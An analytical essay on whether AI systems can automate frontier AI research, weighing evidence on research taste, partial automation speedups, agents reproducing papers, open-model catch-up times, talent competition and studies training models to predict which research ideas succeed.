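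In one of its examples, tens of thousands of training jobs began crashing after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days. An engineer who had seen the fault before might have checked the flag first, but Claude made up for not knowing about it by running tests.

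Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes AI research similarly, as mostly optimising software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces. Its author thinks much of this is software engineering, though he asks readers to assume so rather than arguing for it. He cites a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improvements let a laboratory get about four times as much out of the same computing power each year. Many of these improvements are small changes to a model's design or to how it uses its chips, which gives some support to the view that persistence is enough. But he also notes that returns often diminish. As the easy improvements run out, knowing where to look for the next one presumably becomes more valuable.

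The problem with Anthropic's description is that "see what breaks" can require a lot of know-how. Tens of thousands of crashed jobs are obvious, but SmolLM3's random seed error was harder to notice because it only made the model somewhat worse than its team expected.

Trial and error also works best when each trial uses little computing power. Anthropic itself says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses computing power. An agent can test fifty settings to find the cause of a crash, but not fifty data mixtures on a full-sized model. The argument is strong for debugging and speeding up code, but much weaker for decisions about large training runs.

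### Taste as one more skill

Anthropic says its researchers are still better than AI models at judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach has reached a dead end. But it suggests that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then gain. It notes that models used to be bad at explaining why a joke is funny, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and solving linguistic riddles. It cites two early signs of the same pattern in research: a test in which Claude models suggested next steps for real research sessions, and a safety project in which agents designed their own experiments.

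Jokes are an imperfect comparison because people have published enormous numbers of them, often with explanations, whereas undocumented research know-how is by definition missing from public text. A model could get better at explaining jokes by learning more from data it already had. To improve a model's research taste, a laboratory would have to either supply the data, which brings back the problems of access, or rely on taste emerging as models improve at other things. The second option depends, like Forethought's concession, on how far training on some tasks improves performance at others.

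Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and designs can produce the judgment needed to choose problems. One of its three scenarios for the future is close to Lee's position. In that scenario, the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one is a "capability that cannot come from scaling up training inputs" such as data and computing power. Further progress would then require a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer.

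Anthropic includes this scenario "for completeness" but thinks it is unlikely, because every capability it can measure, including those that are hard to define, has kept improving along the same curve. For example, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

That improvement is striking, but it is little evidence about taste. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The user had already decided what was worth doing. More generally, the curve covers only the capabilities that Anthropic can measure. Taste is hard to measure, and hard to train, largely because finding out whether a choice of problem was good is slow and expensive. Anthropic may well be right, but past success with other skills gives no clear idea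 of when AI systems will acquire taste.

### Leaving the judgment to people

Anthropic argues that research would accelerate even if models never gained good taste, because people could spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that consists of setting direction, while Claude handled the rest. In May, METR (2026), which tests the abilities and risks of AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

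Take a laboratory with 100 researchers who each work 40 hours a week, and suppose that 10% of the work is judgment that only people can supply. The laboratory then uses 400 hours of judgment a week and 3,600 hours of everything else. Now agents take over everything else and do it 20 times faster, while the judgment takes people as long as it always did. By Amdahl's law, a single project runs

1/(0.10 + 0.90/20) ≈ 6.9

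times faster. However fast the agents become, the speedup cannot exceed 1/*h*, where *h* is again the share of the work that stays human, so the ceiling here is 10.

This calculation assumes that people wait while the agents work. If they turn to another project instead, they can spend all 4,000 of their hours on judgment, ten times as many as before, and the laboratory can finish ten times as many projects in a year. With enough agents, the laboratory's total output can therefore reach, but not exceed, the ceiling of 1/*h* without faster agents. Each project still runs only 6.9 times faster. If every project depends on the result of the one before, the laboratory cannot run them side by side, and its output rises only by a factor of 6.9. If the researchers went on supplying only four hours of judgment a week each, the laboratory would produce no more research than before.

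Nobody has a good estimate of *h* for AI research. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports figures that Anthropic used in a study of scientists across all fields. Those scientists typically spend 7.1% of their working time on ideas and hypotheses. If only that work needed people, the ceiling would be about 14. But research taste includes deciding what results mean, and scientists spend another 27.6% of their time analysing data. If all of that needed people too, *h* would be 34.7% and the ceiling would be just under 3.

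The fraction *h* can also change. Anthropic says that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), which suggests that *h* is falling. But automation also creates new work for people. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing much of the code. In the example, if checking the agents' output took people as long as doing another 10% of the original work, the ceiling would drop from 10 to 5.

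Computing power is another constraint, because ten times as many projects need many more experiments. Forethought roughly estimates that if research labour grows tenfold, and labour accounts for about half of software progress and computing power for the rest, software progress becomes 10^0.5, or about three, times as fast. It estimates that overall AI progress, which also depends on hardware, becomes about twice as fast.

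The best evidence on partial automation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. People were still in control and mostly used AI as an assistant. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

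So partial automation can apparently speed up a frontier laboratory before its models have mastered research taste, though how much is less certain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Many of the benchmarks have tasks with clear answers, where missing know-how would show up least.

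Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Their estimates may be much too high, and they describe the latest model, while the 1.9 figure covers a whole year. But if human judgment or computing power were holding back the total, one would also expect such a gap.

Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

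Partial automation also depends on people keeping their judgment, much of which they acquired by doing the work that agents are now taking over. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Experienced researchers can probably draw on what they already know for some years. A newcomer who has only supervised agents may never learn to recognise a suspicious loss curve, and if models have not learned to do it by then, the laboratory will be short of people who can.

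## How much of frontier AI progress depends on undocumented know-how

A shortage of experienced people would matter much less if AI progress needed little of what they know. Outsiders cannot measure that need inside a frontier laboratory, but they can look at how well AI agents reproduce published work, how quickly companies match one another's models, how hard companies compete for staff, and what developers have written about their own training runs.

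### Rebuilding published papers

Li and colleagues come closest to directly measuring how much progress depends on undocumented know-how. Their agent, PaperRepro, had to write programs that reproduced the results of forty machine learning papers from 2025 or later. The papers covered recommendation systems, time series and graph learning (learning from networks of linked items). The score is the gap between the results of the agent's program and those of the official one, as a percentage of the larger result. A program that does not run counts as a gap of 100%.

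The agent starts with what a paper takes from earlier work, which Li and colleagues call relational knowledge. Five language-model reviewers rank the cited papers that have public code, and the agent keeps the few most relevant. For each component, it then decides whether to reuse the old code, adapt it or write new code. In recommendation and time series, over 70% of the first draft came from the cited papers' code.

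Next the agent runs the draft, reads the error messages, training logs and scores, and edits the code until the results are close enough or its budget runs out. It gains somatic knowledge, in Li and colleagues' sense, this way.

To build collective knowledge, the agent had worked through 191 older papers in advance. It grouped papers with similar methods, rebuilt each one, and wrote down patterns that recurred within a group and improved results on 30 other papers. On the first pass it noted basic engineering rules, such as keeping all the data on the same device. By the third pass its notes included broader lessons about which designs work.

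Li and colleagues ran five other agents for comparison, all using the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. ReAct, a general method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, had an average gap of about 80%. AutoReproduce, the best of the five, also looks up code from cited papers, and its average gap was 34.7%. PaperRepro reduced this to 10.0%. Removing one part of PaperRepro at a time had these effects:

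| Version of the agent | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without comparing components with cited code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without notes from other papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting the relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and correcting the code | 49.6% | 52.3% |

For recommendation, these increases add up to about 109 percentage points, more than the largest possible gap, so they can't be read as shares of the missing knowledge. The total is this high because the parts depend on one another. For example, an agent that starts from the wrong cited papers has worse material for every later step. Still, running the code mattered most, which gives some support to the view that agents can learn by experiment.

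But while correcting its code, the agent could compare its results with the paper's, so it knew whether it was still wrong and roughly by how much. Researchers developing a new frontier model have no published results to check against. The score also depends on how close the results are to the published numbers, so in principle an agent could do well with the wrong method. Li and colleagues asked three experts per task to check the code, and the experts rated it 8.5 out of 10 on average, against 6.2 for AutoReproduce, so the agent was probably doing more than matching numbers.

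The remaining gap is below 10% on seven of the ten tasks, but it is 18% on learning the structure of graphs, 20% on recommendations that use images and text, and 25% on detecting anomalies in time series. Li and colleagues do not establish how much of the gap comes from tacit knowledge and how much from ordinary programming errors.

Another of their findings suggests that much of the "collective" knowledge was unrecorded rather than tacit. Notes written by a smaller model, Qwen3-Next, also helped larger models, so the lessons in them could be written down by one model and used by another.

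The study suggests that papers leave out much of what a programmer needs, and that related code and repeated test runs supply most of it. Both were available here because researchers in these academic fields publish their code. Toner and colleagues think a realistic test for frontier research would probably need a laboratory's training code, datasets and records of past experiments, which are private. The study also starts from finished papers, so somebody had already chosen the problem and found a method that worked.

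### How quickly rivals catch up

If frontier models depended on knowledge that only their makers had, competitors should need a long time to match them. Most measurements of this lag concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Epoch AI compares these with closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for general capability. From January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months. From January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

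This measure of the lag is generous because Epoch treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of resampled sets of scores. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the recent lag would be six months.

Other estimates of the lag vary. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and finds that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, matched what a closed model had achieved 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

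The time open models take to match closed ones may also be getting shorter with each new kind of model. An open-weight model took over a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. It finds that the time has halved from era to era, most recently to 4.8 months for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The paper's explanation is that rivals identify the main advances and reverse-engineer them, so "nothing stays secret forever".

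The best-known case is OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 without publishing the method. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a model that performed comparably, according to *Reasoning Revealed*. The full DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview.

DeepSeek also published its recipe, which Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* breaks down into four stages. DeepSeek first trained the model on examples of reasoning produced by an earlier model, R1-Zero. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Next, it trained the model on selected good answers, three-quarters of them to reasoning problems and the rest to general requests. A final round of reinforcement learning combined problems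 with checkable answers and general preferences about how a model should respond.

Whether R1 had caught up with o1 depends on the test. It was still 12.1 points behind on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after the preview of o1. By then several other laboratories had reasoning models too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method only about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

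A short lag between closed models and the open-weight models that match them leaves developers little time to learn secrets. Epoch assumes that a new training run takes about three months. If an open-weight model appears four months after the closed model it matches, its developer had only about a month to work out how to build it, unless the work began earlier. The developer must therefore have received leaked know-how, rediscovered it quickly, or already had most of it. In any of these cases, undocumented knowledge would not keep competitors away from the frontier for long.

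Announcing a result may itself help other laboratories reproduce it. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others put much more effort into it. They also know roughly where to look. When Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outsiders learned the general design but not the details. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90%. Missing know-how may explain some of the difference, but the academics probably also used only about half as much computing.

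### What the lag leaves out

Release dates make a laboratory's lead look shorter than it is. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If a rival matches such a model four months after release, the know-how behind it may have been exclusive for up to eleven months. Toner and colleagues expect that companies may keep their best models to themselves for longer as automated research matters more to their competitive position, which would hide more of their lead. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones.

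A bigger problem with using the lag as evidence about automation is that rivals employ experts. DeepSeek's researchers already knew how to train large models when OpenAI announced o1. They could fill in the unpublished parts because they had much of the same research know-how as OpenAI's researchers. An AI system that has learned only from public text may not have that know-how, so DeepSeek's speed is little evidence of how such a system would do. The lag is evidence of how well companies keep secrets from experts, but much weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, which experts at different companies can share without anyone having written it down.

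Rivals also still have to learn a lot for themselves. According to Epoch AI's data, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on computing for experiments than for final training runs. If they could have learned everything they needed from public text and gossip, they could have saved most of that money. But they may also be running experiments to find improvements of their own, so this spending is only indirect evidence of missing know-how.

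People carry knowledge between companies too. Epoch mentions gossip among researchers and moves in both directions between OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. When a rival catches up because it hired someone from the leader, the short lag is evidence that the know-how mattered.

Finally, a company can train its model on the answers of a better one, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it. At around 10,000 tokens each, a figure Epoch takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, that would be 100 billion tokens. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models.

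Distillation can transfer a skill to a rival's model without the rival's staff learning how the original developer produced it. The lag in capability would then be shorter than the lag in know-how. Distillation is unlikely to fully explain how rivals catch up, because Epoch thinks a company still needs its own reinforcement learning to build reasoning across many kinds of task. R1 may not have needed OpenAI's answers. DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Tunstall, of Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but he said other laboratories' attempts to replicate the recipe suggested that it was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

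Missing know-how probably explains only part of the already short lag behind the frontier, because the trailing companies also have less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with so much less can't run as many experiments or train models as large, so they would probably trail the frontier even if they knew everything Anthropic knows. Epoch concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

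On balance, the time other companies have taken to catch up is good evidence that *withheld* knowledge does not protect a frontier laboratory's lead for much more than a year, and often less. It doesn't show how much a laboratory needs experienced people, because every company that has caught up had some.

### Pay, lawsuits and the case of Meta

Competition for those people became unusually intense in 2025. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the claim was misleading and that only a few people in leadership roles might get offers that large.

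Even so, a company that can read every published paper for free was evidently willing to pay a fortune for certain people. This is strong evidence that it valued something they had, but it is hard to tell what. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, a researcher who makes all of it 1% more productive is worth $100 million a year, whether the improvement comes from a former employer's secrets, good research taste or unusual intelligence. Hiring the researcher also takes them away from a competitor.

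Pay for junior staff is a little more informative. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Junior researchers cannot have much frontier know-how, so a good part of what companies pay must reflect ability, or simply the going rate where AI companies are rich.

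Lawsuits are more specific evidence that secrets matter. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging a wider effort to obtain its secrets by hiring its staff. OpenAI denied this, and Musk's long feud with Altman may have been part of the motive for suing.

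Trade secret cases are mostly about withheld knowledge, because a company can prove in court that someone copied a file but would find it much harder to sue over a former employee's sense of which experiments are worth running. California, where most of these companies have their main offices, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Researchers there can legally take their tacit knowledge to a new employer, so the number of lawsuits doesn't show how much of it moves between companies.

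Meta's recent history is the closest thing to a test of whether a company can buy know-how. Meta already had experienced researchers and far more money than DeepSeek when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model was a disappointment. Cloutier and colleagues say it quickly ended the enthusiasm for open models that DeepSeek's R1 had created. In June Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

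The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 155.1, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, scored 157.7. So Meta went from a failure to roughly the frontier within a year, and most of that year came after the hiring.

This fits the idea that Meta had lacked know-how, but plenty of other things changed too. Meta got new leadership and closer ties to a data supplier, and kept spending heavily on computing. The whole field also learned a lot in that year. DeepSeek published its recipe for reasoning models less than three months before Llama 4 came out, too late to shape most of Meta's work on that model, while the team behind Muse Spark could use the recipe from the start.

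Other companies also got fairly close without any such hiring campaign. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 appeared twelve days after Muse Spark and scored 151.6, only 3.5 points lower, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Moonshot may have had help from Claude's answers, if Anthropic's accusation is true. Still, the comparison makes it hard to credit the new recruits with most of Meta's recovery. Even with them, Meta took about nine months to release a model, so whatever know-how they brought did not produce results immediately.

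### What developers have written down

Some developers have tried to write down their know-how. The *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023), by Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, mostly at Google, is a guide to choosing the settings for a training run.

Much of their advice turns research taste into a procedure. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network works better with more layers. The best learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, may differ between the smaller and larger networks, so using the smaller network's best rate for both would make the comparison unfair. The playbook therefore tells readers to tune the learning rate separately for each network. An experienced researcher may do this without thinking, but anyone can follow the written instruction, and so can a language model.

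In 2022, Meta published its team's working logbook alongside OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that it trained on 992 chips. The logbook records problems that came up during training. Hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months.

The entries on one recurring problem show how much such a record can convey. The loss sometimes climbed and did not come back down. The team learned to rescue the run by restarting from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate, and it learned which copy to choose. The software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor so that very small numbers would not round to zero, and reduced this factor whenever the numbers became too large. When training was about to collapse, the factor tended to fall sharply towards zero while the signals in the network's last layer grew sharply. So the team looked for a copy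 where the factor was still at least 1 and after which those signals would shrink.

That gives a reader a symptom, a remedy and a rule for applying it. No ordinary paper of the time would have included all three, and they could save somebody training a similar model days of work.

Readers cannot learn from the entries why the loss diverged, though, or what would have happened if the team had waited, since it could hardly afford to run the model twice. Readers also have to judge for themselves how much to reduce the learning rate for another model. The warning sign is specific to one number format, and many later projects use a format that does not need the scaling factor, so their teams have to look for other signs.

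Logbooks of this kind also record only what the team thought worth writing down. Some open projects reduce the amount of unrecorded knowledge by publishing nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, code and intermediate copies of its Olmo models. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, announces its experiments publicly before running them, so failures stay on record along with successes.

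Public know-how seems to be enough for excellent work at a modest scale. According to Epoch AI, the openly developed Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many tokens, although its training included some distillation from other models. Olmo 3's largest version has 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as OPT-175B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable records of how they train their best models, and at the scale of those models a team has far fewer chances to learn from a failed run.

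## Learning research judgment from papers, logs and code

Frontier laboratories do not publish logbooks like the one for OPT-175B, but they can give their own models any such records they have kept. It is less clear that a model can learn judgment from records that were not written to teach it.

### What a laboratory records

| Record | What it shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code history | Every change to the training programs, with its date and author | Changes that somebody considered but never made |
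| Experiment tracker | The settings and results of each run, including failures | Why anyone thought the run was worth doing |
| Documents | Plans, proposals and reports on finished work | Doubts that the writer kept private |
| Messages | Some of the reasons for decisions | Anything people settled by talking |
| Agent sessions | Each command, its output and the corrections people made | What a person noticed before making a correction |

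It is hard to learn much from one record on its own. Suppose the SmolLM3 team had tested its 25% share of code inside a closed laboratory. The tracker would show that scores on English tests fell, and the code history that the team then cut the share to 10%. Perhaps only a message would explain why the team kept any code at all. Together, the records give a complete case of what the researchers saw, what they did and how it turned out. But somebody has to match them up, and a message like "last night's run looks bad, let's drop it" doesn't identify the run.

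Recordings of staff at work could fill in some of the missing steps. Forethought points out that a finished financial model does not show how an expert built it. Similarly, a finished change to training code does not show that the researcher first spent an hour looking at one stretch of a loss curve. Meta's recordings of its employees captured this level of detail, but Meta made them to teach ordinary computer use, so they provide little evidence about whether such recordings can teach research.

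All this is a small amount of text by the standards of language models. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and each writes 4,000 words a day in messages, documents and code, on 250 days a year. That makes

1,000 × 4,000 × 250 = 1 billion words

a year, or about 1.3 billion tokens. SmolLM3, a small model, trained on 11 trillion tokens, over 8,000 times as many. Even if the researchers wrote five times as much, a year of their writing would come to less than a thousandth of SmolLM3's training data.

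Agents produce far more text than people do. If each researcher's agents generate a million tokens a day, they add another 250 billion tokens a year, equal to about 2% of SmolLM3's training data. Text written by people would then make up about 0.5% of the laboratory's records, but it would contain most of the reasons for research decisions.

It may be better, however, to count decisions than words. If each researcher makes one decision a week that the tracker later shows to have been good or bad, the laboratory collects about 50,000 examples in a 50-week year. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) needed only 6,000 examples to make a model much better at predicting which research ideas would work. A laboratory's records may therefore be large enough to improve a model already trained in the field, though they are too small to train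 one from scratch.

### Ways to teach a model from records

The simplest method is to train the model further by having it predict the next word of the laboratory's documents, as it did with public text. This works best for things the documents mention often. Forethought notes that today's models understand the transformer because they have seen it in millions of posts, tutorials and programs, and that the original paper alone would not have been enough. A laboratory's newest technique may appear in only a handful of documents. Models could write more examples, but Forethought warns that training only on machine-written text often works less well than training on a mix that includes some human writing.

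A laboratory can also train a model to imitate the decisions in its records. The model will copy mistakes too, unless the laboratory uses the tracker to remove decisions that turned out badly.

Practice environments use known outcomes directly to train models. A laboratory hides the result of a finished experiment, asks the model to predict it and rewards a correct answer. This requires few additional resources because the experiment has already been run. The same method works with code. A laboratory can delete a working function, ask an agent to rewrite it and compare what the two versions do.

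With retrieval, the agent searches the records while it works and reads what it finds, without any change to the model's weights. It can use a document the day somebody writes it, but it gets only what the document states, and usually only if it decides to search.

### Predicting which idea will work

Wen and colleagues used published papers as their records. Their model was given descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and predicted which had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that people had checked. At least one idea in each pair came out after June 2024, when the training data of their base model, GPT-4.1, ended.

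Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time using a program that searched older papers for relevant evidence. Training it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs raised this to 77%. The older GPT-3.5 improved only from 45% to 53.7% after training on the same data, which suggests that the examples do not contain a trivial pattern that any model could learn.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers and had five of them judge each of 45 harder pairs in their own areas. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the trained system on 29. Counting only the best performer on each topic, which favors the humans, raises their score to 27.

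These experts spent about nine minutes on each judgment. On average, an expert sided with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. So the system beat experts who hardly agreed with one another about these pairs, and its lead of seven pairs out of 45 is not very secure.

A more worrying possibility is that the model learned to recognise which idea was the paper's own. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, and people seldom publish a method of their own that lost. But Wen and colleagues found that the system did about as well when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it either. It was mildly biased towards complicated and specialised ideas.

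The system was also tested on unpublished ideas, half written by an AI agent and half by experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The system was right on 21 of 33 comparisons, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the system can judge new ideas, which is the ability that matters most to a laboratory.

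Measured results are the best substitute for good judgment these studies use, because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the idea. However, they do not show whether the benchmark was worth improving on or whether the better method justified the resources it required. An idea that improves results at academic scale may also not help in a frontier model.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its outcomes from public leaderboards and reports that small trained models match or beat frontier models at predicting which ideas will do better. It does not show that using such a model to choose ideas leads to better research. A laboratory could test this more easily than an academic group, because its experiment tracker also contains the failures that papers leave out.

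### Citations and expert opinion

Experimental results are expensive to collect, while citation counts are available for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used 720,341 pairs of papers to train models to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. The models read only the titles and abstracts, and both papers in a pair came from the same field and period. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen3 rose from 69.7% to 82.7%.

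The skill carried over to other data. The model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which came after its training period, and 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had received better reviews. It also kept a gain of 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs linked to the same academic or about closely related topics, so it was not relying only on famous names or fashionable subjects.

GPT-5.4, however, scored 81.6% with no special training. A strong general model apparently learns most of this skill from public text, so it cannot account for much of the know-how that only frontier laboratories have.

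Abstracts also usually mention results, so the model is judging finished work. Judging an idea without its results is much harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at ranking 38 papers by how fast they gained citations, based on descriptions of the methods with the results removed. All 38 papers were about reinforcement learning for reasoning, mathematics or code, so the models could not simply pick the more popular topic. These models are older than GPT-5.4, which may explain part of the difference.

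Citations measure what other researchers found useful or interesting. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, their model correctly picks a paper about a training algorithm over one about generating training data, reasoning that methods for generating data go out of date faster. That reasoning is sensible, but it would apply equally if the algorithm barely worked. Citations also miss important papers that people discover late, and they don't cover unpublished work, which is most of what a frontier laboratory does.

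Tong and colleagues then trained a model to propose research. The model read a paper and wrote several ideas for a follow-up. A smaller model trained on citations compared the ideas with one another, and training rewarded those that won most often. A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. The figure was still 73% when the smaller model had not been trained on citations, so most of the improvement did not depend on citation training. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so it is unknown whether they were better.

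*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert opinions instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their scores with a partner and revised them.

Their independent scores barely predicted what another researcher would prefer, with agreement of only 53%. After the discussions, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68%, but only for judgments the researcher was highly confident in. The benchmark therefore uses only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least 2 points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the remaining 92 comparisons 77% of the time.

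The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues conclude that models do worse than human researchers. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could talk to a partner. One author agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

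Part of the gap seems to come from the models misunderstanding the task. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed tests for, and the models dwelt on how well it did so despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 comparisons between answers to different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 comparisons between answers to the same question. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 by 17 percentage points.

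*TASTE* tested the judgment that models already have, without training them. Baig and colleagues did show the models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments. This helped only some models, and the models' explanations suggest that they often just worked out which techniques a particular researcher liked. A laboratory that trains a model to imitate its staff could run into the same problem on a larger scale.

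The larger difficulty is that experts may be wrong. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting results, so a model could match experts' preferences perfectly and still choose badly. The most common cause of disagreement in *TASTE* (23% of cases) was differing expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could settle many of these disagreements, but nobody ran the proposals.

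Reading a page for ten minutes may also be a poor way to exercise taste. A good researcher may be no better than anyone else at guessing which proposal will succeed, but much quicker to notice that a project has gone wrong, a skill that none of these studies would detect.

### Judgments that a model cannot explain

Lee objected that notes can pass on only what their writer can put into words. Training on outcomes avoids this problem because the model never needs to see the reasons. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on the answers alone was right 77% of the time. When they trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using its own reasoning from cases where it had answered correctly, it was right only 48% of the time.

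This means that the successful model learned to make judgments without learning to justify them, but it does not prove that the reasons are impossible to state. Wen and colleagues suspect that their model's reasoning was bad, since a model that guesses will sometimes reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much gets lost when people have to state their criteria. They collected real judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including which papers a conference accepted and which pieces of code a project adopted. For each kind of judgment they compared three predictors:

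- one that used only checks a program can perform, such as whether code passes its tests;
- one that added criteria written in words, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives, which a language model then scored;
- one that also learned directly from the texts and the judgments.

They scored each predictor by how often it would rank a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so that guessing scores 0.5. The share of the predictable judgment that people can state is then

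(score with stated criteria − 0.5) / (score of the trained model − 0.5).

For example, if the stated criteria score 0.65 and the trained model scores 0.75, the share is 0.15/0.25, or 60%.

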